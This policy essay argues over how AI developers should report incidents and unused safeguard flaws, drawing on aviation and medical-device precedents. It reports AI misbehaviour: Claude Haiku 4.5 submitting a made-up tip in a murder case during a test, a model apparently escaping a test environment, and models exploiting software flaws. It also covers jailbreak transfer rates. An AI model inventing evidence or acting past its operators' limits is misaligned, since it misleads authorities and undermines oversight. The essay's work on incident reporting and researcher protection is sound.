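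The case that drew the most criticism involved a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had told it to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18 it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip claiming it might have information and had seen someone matching the description. The instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The police later found the tip in their records, where it had been marked as spam and no homicide detective had seen it.

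Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7. The police department called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. The delay was 81 days by the department's own dates, and 72 of those days passed before Anthropic discovered the tip.

Those 72 days are a problem for any law whose deadline starts when the company learns of an incident, because such a deadline would not have made Anthropic look sooner. If the Code's five-day deadline had applied to the tip, Anthropic's report would have been due on October 3, only four days before it told the police. Under California's 15-day deadline, it would have been due on October 13.

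For part of that time, Anthropic was already reviewing transcripts of its cybersecurity tests. It had begun the review on July 23, five days after the tip, and stopped the tests the same day. But the Philadelphia test was not a hacking exercise, which may be why the review took so long to reach it. The Code requires signatories to look for incidents, but mainly in outside sources such as police reports, news and research, none of which would have included a tip sitting in a spam folder. OpenAI's proposal that California require developers to monitor models during evaluations is more useful here, provided the monitoring covers harmless-looking tasks as well as hacking tests.

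Anthropic probably did not have to report the tip under any of the rules in the table. The tip injured nobody, damaged no infrastructure or property, and did not obviously breach an obligation protecting fundamental rights. It is also hard to describe a submission through a public form as a cybersecurity breach. The cases in which Claude exploited software flaws to run commands are closer to one, and a signatory would find it harder to justify not reporting them. Anthropic judged that all the cases it found in these categories had "minimal real-world impact". That seems fair for the tip, which went to spam, although that was due more to the police department's filter than to any safeguard of Anthropic's.

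After the discoveries, Anthropic stopped running some public evaluations, moved others offline, and restricted what its models could do with internet tools. It also built software to detect and block similar behavior.

### A duty with no stated penalty

The White House responded the same day. The leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, the task force President Trump had announced five days earlier, said AI companies must "immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," they added. Curi and colleagues point out that the statement included no penalty for companies that fail to disclose incidents.

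The statement also named no law. It referred to the voluntary accord that the leading developers had signed in September. According to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, that accord does not mention notifying regulators or set reporting deadlines, and the task force is not a regulator. A company that ignored the demand would risk the administration's anger, which Anthropic has reason to take seriously, but it is not clear that it would break any law.

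A week later, three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. They introduced the term "SI control incident" (SI stands for super intelligence). According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, such an incident occurs when an agent undermines its operator's rules or safeguards, including "implicit" ones, by doing something significant that nobody told it to do, even if no outsider is harmed.

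The word "implicit" matters for the false tip because Anthropic's instructions did not forbid submitting forms, but any reasonable operator would expect a model not to invent evidence in a murder case. Whether one tip is "significant" is less certain. If it isn't, it might still be a "control near-miss", an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident. The agencies offer channels for reporting both incidents and near-misses.

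A jailbreak is not a control incident under this definition, because the agencies treat an action induced by an attacker, for example through a prompt injection, as instructed. Hoefer reports that the task force is separately considering breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, and has put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a reporting process. Until that process exists, the federal government has a fairly precise term for a model that misbehaves on its own but no equivalent term for a defeated safeguard.

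By November the task force was proposing incentives for companies to report. At a White House meeting, officials urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, with a possible extension, according to a Bloomberg story carried in Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. An official said the standards agencies had used to decide when to act might deter companies from sharing important information.

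The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill, would require companies to be able to shut down their models or suspend risky accounts, and to report to the Department of Homeland Security when they did so, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). A company would have to report a safeguard bypass if it suspended accounts to contain it, but apparently not if it fixed the bypass without suspending accounts or shutting down the model.

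### Why report a flaw before it causes harm?

The best argument for an earlier duty is that companies' models often share flaws. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues developed attacks on open models and tried them on closed models they could not inspect. The attacks succeeded up to 84 percent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66 percent against Google's PaLM 2, but only 2.1 percent against Anthropic's Claude. Those models are long out of date, so the figures are a poor guide to how well today's safeguards work. But they show that a finder cannot assume a flaw is limited to one company or affects every company equally. A warning may let a developer learn of a flaw months before an attacker would have exposed it, and checking a warning that turns out not to apply takes only a few hours.

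The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement covers only its own members.

Arnold and Llerena object that state laws make reporting conditional on facts that only an investigation can establish, such as whether a model deceived its developer or whether an event shows increased catastrophic risk, when the report is supposed to prompt that investigation. They would instead require reports of information likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of a risk, including evidence that a safety or security measure failed. A jailbreak that defeats all of a model's safeguards would seem to qualify, even if no one has used it.

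Companies mostly choose what to reveal. OpenAI volunteered a summary of the Hugging Face attack. But when Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, outsiders still did not know how hard the test environment had been to escape, how OpenAI had detected the breach, or whether it had seen similar behavior before. They add that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that say nothing. Anthropic's October report also left out the names of the organizations involved, at the request of some of them, and the details of the visa applications came from the State Department.

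Companies also promise little in their published policies. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found no published framework from Anthropic for reporting serious incidents, but it did find a promise to notify a U.S. government entity if a model needed stronger protections than Anthropic's second safety level. That promise depends on how dangerous a model is, so a flaw in the model's safeguards would not trigger it.

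The gap also limits diplomacy. In September, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel between their governments for reporting AI incidents. Delo notes that neither country's companies currently provide the information the channel would need.

Even supporters of a reporting duty disagree about when it should begin. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would impose a legal duty to report AI incidents, but only after deployment. The Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's website cases happened during testing, so such a regime would fit them badly. Arnold and Llerena want the law to focus more on models that companies use internally, since these are often more capable than the public versions and may have fewer safeguards.

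### Proposals to protect the people who find flaws

A reporting duty on developers does not help much if outsiders are afraid to tell them about flaws. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues described how companies' terms of service can forbid safety testing and how companies can suspend the accounts of people who do it. They asked developers to promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow disclosure rules, and not to close those researchers' accounts.

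Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues went further in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), which brought together specialists in software security, machine learning, law and policy. They made three recommendations:

- Researchers should use a standard flaw report and follow agreed rules of engagement, so that a developer can reproduce the problem and judge its urgency.
- Developers should run disclosure programs that accept a wide range of flaws, including ones that are not security bugs, and should protect good-faith researchers from legal action.
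- Someone should build shared infrastructure to send a report to everyone the flaw may affect.

Shared infrastructure would let a finder submit one report about a flaw that affects several models, instead of contacting each developer separately. FLARE-AI (2026) is a later proposal for such a system.

A case from 2023 shows that private disclosure can work for model flaws. Researchers found that a simple type of request could make ChatGPT release text from its training data, including personal information. They told OpenAI at the end of August and published 90 days later. But the process depended on the researchers' patience and OpenAI's goodwill, and the company had no legal duty to tell anyone else.

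A developer can agree not to sue researchers, but its promise does not bind prosecutors or rival companies. Since 2022, the U.S. Justice Department has had a policy of not charging good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. That policy was written with computer security in mind, so it may be unclear whether it covers testing a chatbot for dangerous medical advice.

None of the 2025 recommendations would require developers to report flaws to a government. A state could adopt the researcher protections by statute and leave mandatory reporting for later. This order seems sensible because the protections bring in more reports without forcing officials to store them.

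### The objections

The most practical objection is volume. A single frontier model can have tens or hundreds of universal jailbreaks. If each variation counted as a separate flaw, a developer could send thousands of reports a year, most of them about behavior that officials already understood. The likely recipients are also small. The U.S. government's main AI testing center has an annual budget of about $15 million, compared with nearly $90 million for its British counterpart, according to Delo. The maintainers struggling with AI-found bugs face a similar problem, with reports arriving faster than anyone can read them.

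It is also less clear what officials should do about a model flaw that has no complete fix. Supporters of a reporting duty can answer that officials could still warn other developers, ask for closer monitoring, or advise a hospital not to connect a vulnerable agent to its records. But these responses make sense only for serious flaws, which is an argument for a high reporting threshold.

Reporting also exposes a company to legal risk. A candid report describes what failed, when the company discovered it, and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer observes that this information would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to an engineer trying to prevent a repeat. California's lawsuit against OpenAI illustrates the concern. A company might respond by writing vaguer reports, or by searching less hard for flaws it would then have to disclose. To address the second problem, Arnold and Llerena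 propose minimum testing requirements, so that a company cannot avoid the duty to report by not looking for flaws. The Code already sets similar requirements for its signatories, but U.S. law does not.

Part of the disagreement may come from using "report" for two activities. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes a workshop that separated them. Incident reporting is a formal notification to a designated authority about a qualifying event. Information sharing is a continuing exchange, in several directions, meant for learning and prevention. An unused jailbreak fits the second description much better. Treating it as an incident would bring deadlines, lawyers and penalties to a problem that engineers at rival companies might otherwise settle quickly. But if companies can leave an exchange at any time, the public has no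 assurance that they share the worst flaws.

### The 2023 letter against the 24-hour rule

The objection about secrecy has already been seriously tested once, during the negotiation of the Cyber Resilience Act. The Commission's 2022 draft would have required manufacturers to send ENISA details of an actively exploited vulnerability within 24 hours. On October 3, 2023, dozens of security experts from companies, universities and civil society groups published an open letter asking lawmakers to reconsider.

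They argued that governments could use the reports for spying or surveillance. They also argued that a collection of unpatched vulnerabilities, spread across many agencies, would attract attackers, and that one leak could expose users of many products at once. Finally, they argued that the rule might damage coordinated disclosure, because researchers would hesitate to tell a manufacturer about a flaw if governments had to be told before it was fixed.

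The signatories suggested dropping the requirement or rewriting it. Under their rewrite, manufacturers would report within 72 hours after a fix or other effective mitigation became available, without the technical details that would let someone reproduce the attack. Agencies could not use the information for intelligence or offensive purposes, and manufacturers would not have to report vulnerabilities exploited only in good-faith research.

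Lawmakers kept the 24 hours but changed what happens in them:

| What the experts asked for | What the final Act provides |
|---|---|
| No report until a fix or mitigation exists | A warning within 24 hours, fix or no fix, but with very little detail |
| Fewer agencies holding the information | One national CSIRT receives the report along with ENISA; the CSIRT may delay passing it on, and in exceptional cases ENISA at first gets only part of it |
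| No duty to report good-faith research | The preamble excludes vulnerabilities that people discover without malicious intent through good-faith testing |
| A ban on intelligence and offensive use | No express ban |

Other groups had lobbied on the same points, so the outcome cannot be credited to the letter alone. The compromise did not remove the experts' main fear, because governments still learn of a vulnerability before the manufacturer has fixed it, though in the first day they may learn little more than that it exists.

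The fear would be more justified if the duty covered unused model flaws. At least one attacker already knows about each vulnerability that a manufacturer must report under the Cyber Resilience Act, so it is no longer fully secret. An unused jailbreak may still be, and an official database would be one more place from which it could leak. Katie Moussouris has made the same objection to the Gold Eagle clearinghouse. The PHP leak in October showed that even a rumor can be enough to compromise secrecy.

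The remedy lawmakers chose could also work for AI. A first notice could give the type of flaw, its severity, the models affected and whether the developer has contained it. The working technique would stay with the developer and any rival that needed it for testing. Officials could ask for more when they had a reason to, so they would store only a few of the dangerous details.

### What aviation and medical devices show

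For decades, other industries have asked people to report problems before anyone gets hurt. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) drew on these industries' reporting systems to argue that AI needs both mandatory and voluntary reporting. The best-known voluntary system is in American aviation.

NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976 on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can confidentially report mistakes and close calls to it. The system has received more than two million reports, with roughly 100,000 a year in recent years. At least two analysts read each report, and NASA removes the names before adding reports to a public database.

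People report partly because they get something in return. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it to NASA within 10 days. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA cannot punish anyone, so pilots can report without confessing to the regulator. A body without enforcement powers could similarly receive reports of AI flaws and pass on the lessons. The task force favors a 12-month limit on liability, which is a cruder version of this bargain because it seems to protect the company without requiring a prompt report.

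The comparison with NASA has limits. NASA's reports come from individuals describing what they saw, but five or six companies would supply most reports about frontier models, so a reader could often guess which company wrote an anonymous report. NASA also warns that its reports cannot show how common a problem is, because people choose whether to send them, and the same would be true of voluntary reports about jailbreaks.

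U.S. medical device law offers a closer precedent because it already requires some flaws to be reported before they cause harm. Manufacturers must tell the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again, even if it hurt nobody the first time. They normally have 30 days, or five working days if the problem requires urgent action to protect public health. For example, an infusion pump that stops by itself while no patient is connected can be reportable.

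The duty to report medical device problems produces more than two million reports a year, but many are late or incomplete. Everhart and colleagues (2025) examined about 4.4 million manufacturer reports from 2019 to 2022 in the *BMJ*. Manufacturers had sent 71 percent within 30 days of learning of the event and about 9 percent after more than six months. Many of the rest had missing or unusable dates. A 1986 study by Congress's audit office, done before hospitals were required to report, found that less than 1 percent of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA.

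The FDA tried to control the volume of reports by letting some manufacturers file summaries of well-known problems instead of individual reports. This saved work, but the summaries did not go into the public database. In 2019, Kaiser Health News revealed that manufacturers had reported 1.1 million incidents this way since 2016, and that doctors checking the safety of the devices they used could not see them. The FDA ended the program that year and published the data.

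These figures suggest that a duty to report every flaw in frontier models would be a mistake, but that a narrow duty could work. Arnold and Llerena propose a short notice first, a fuller account after the company has dealt with the problem, and periodic or aggregated reports for non-urgent matters. Suppose a developer finds 300 ways around its safeguards in three months. Four give real help with mass-casualty weapons or major cyberattacks, and one of these also works on a competitor's model. The developer would have to file 300 reports under a broad duty, but under a narrow one it would send four short notices within days, warn the competitor about the shared flaw, and include the other 296 as a number in a quarterly summary. Making the summary public would make it easier to avoid the FDA's mistake.

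The developer would still decide which four were serious. Device makers make a similar judgment about malfunctions, but the FDA can inspect their complaint files and see what they left out. The AI Office has comparable powers to demand documents from developers. No U.S. federal agency does, so a narrow American reporting duty would depend on the companies' own judgment of which flaws were serious unless Congress also let someone inspect the 296 that went unreported.
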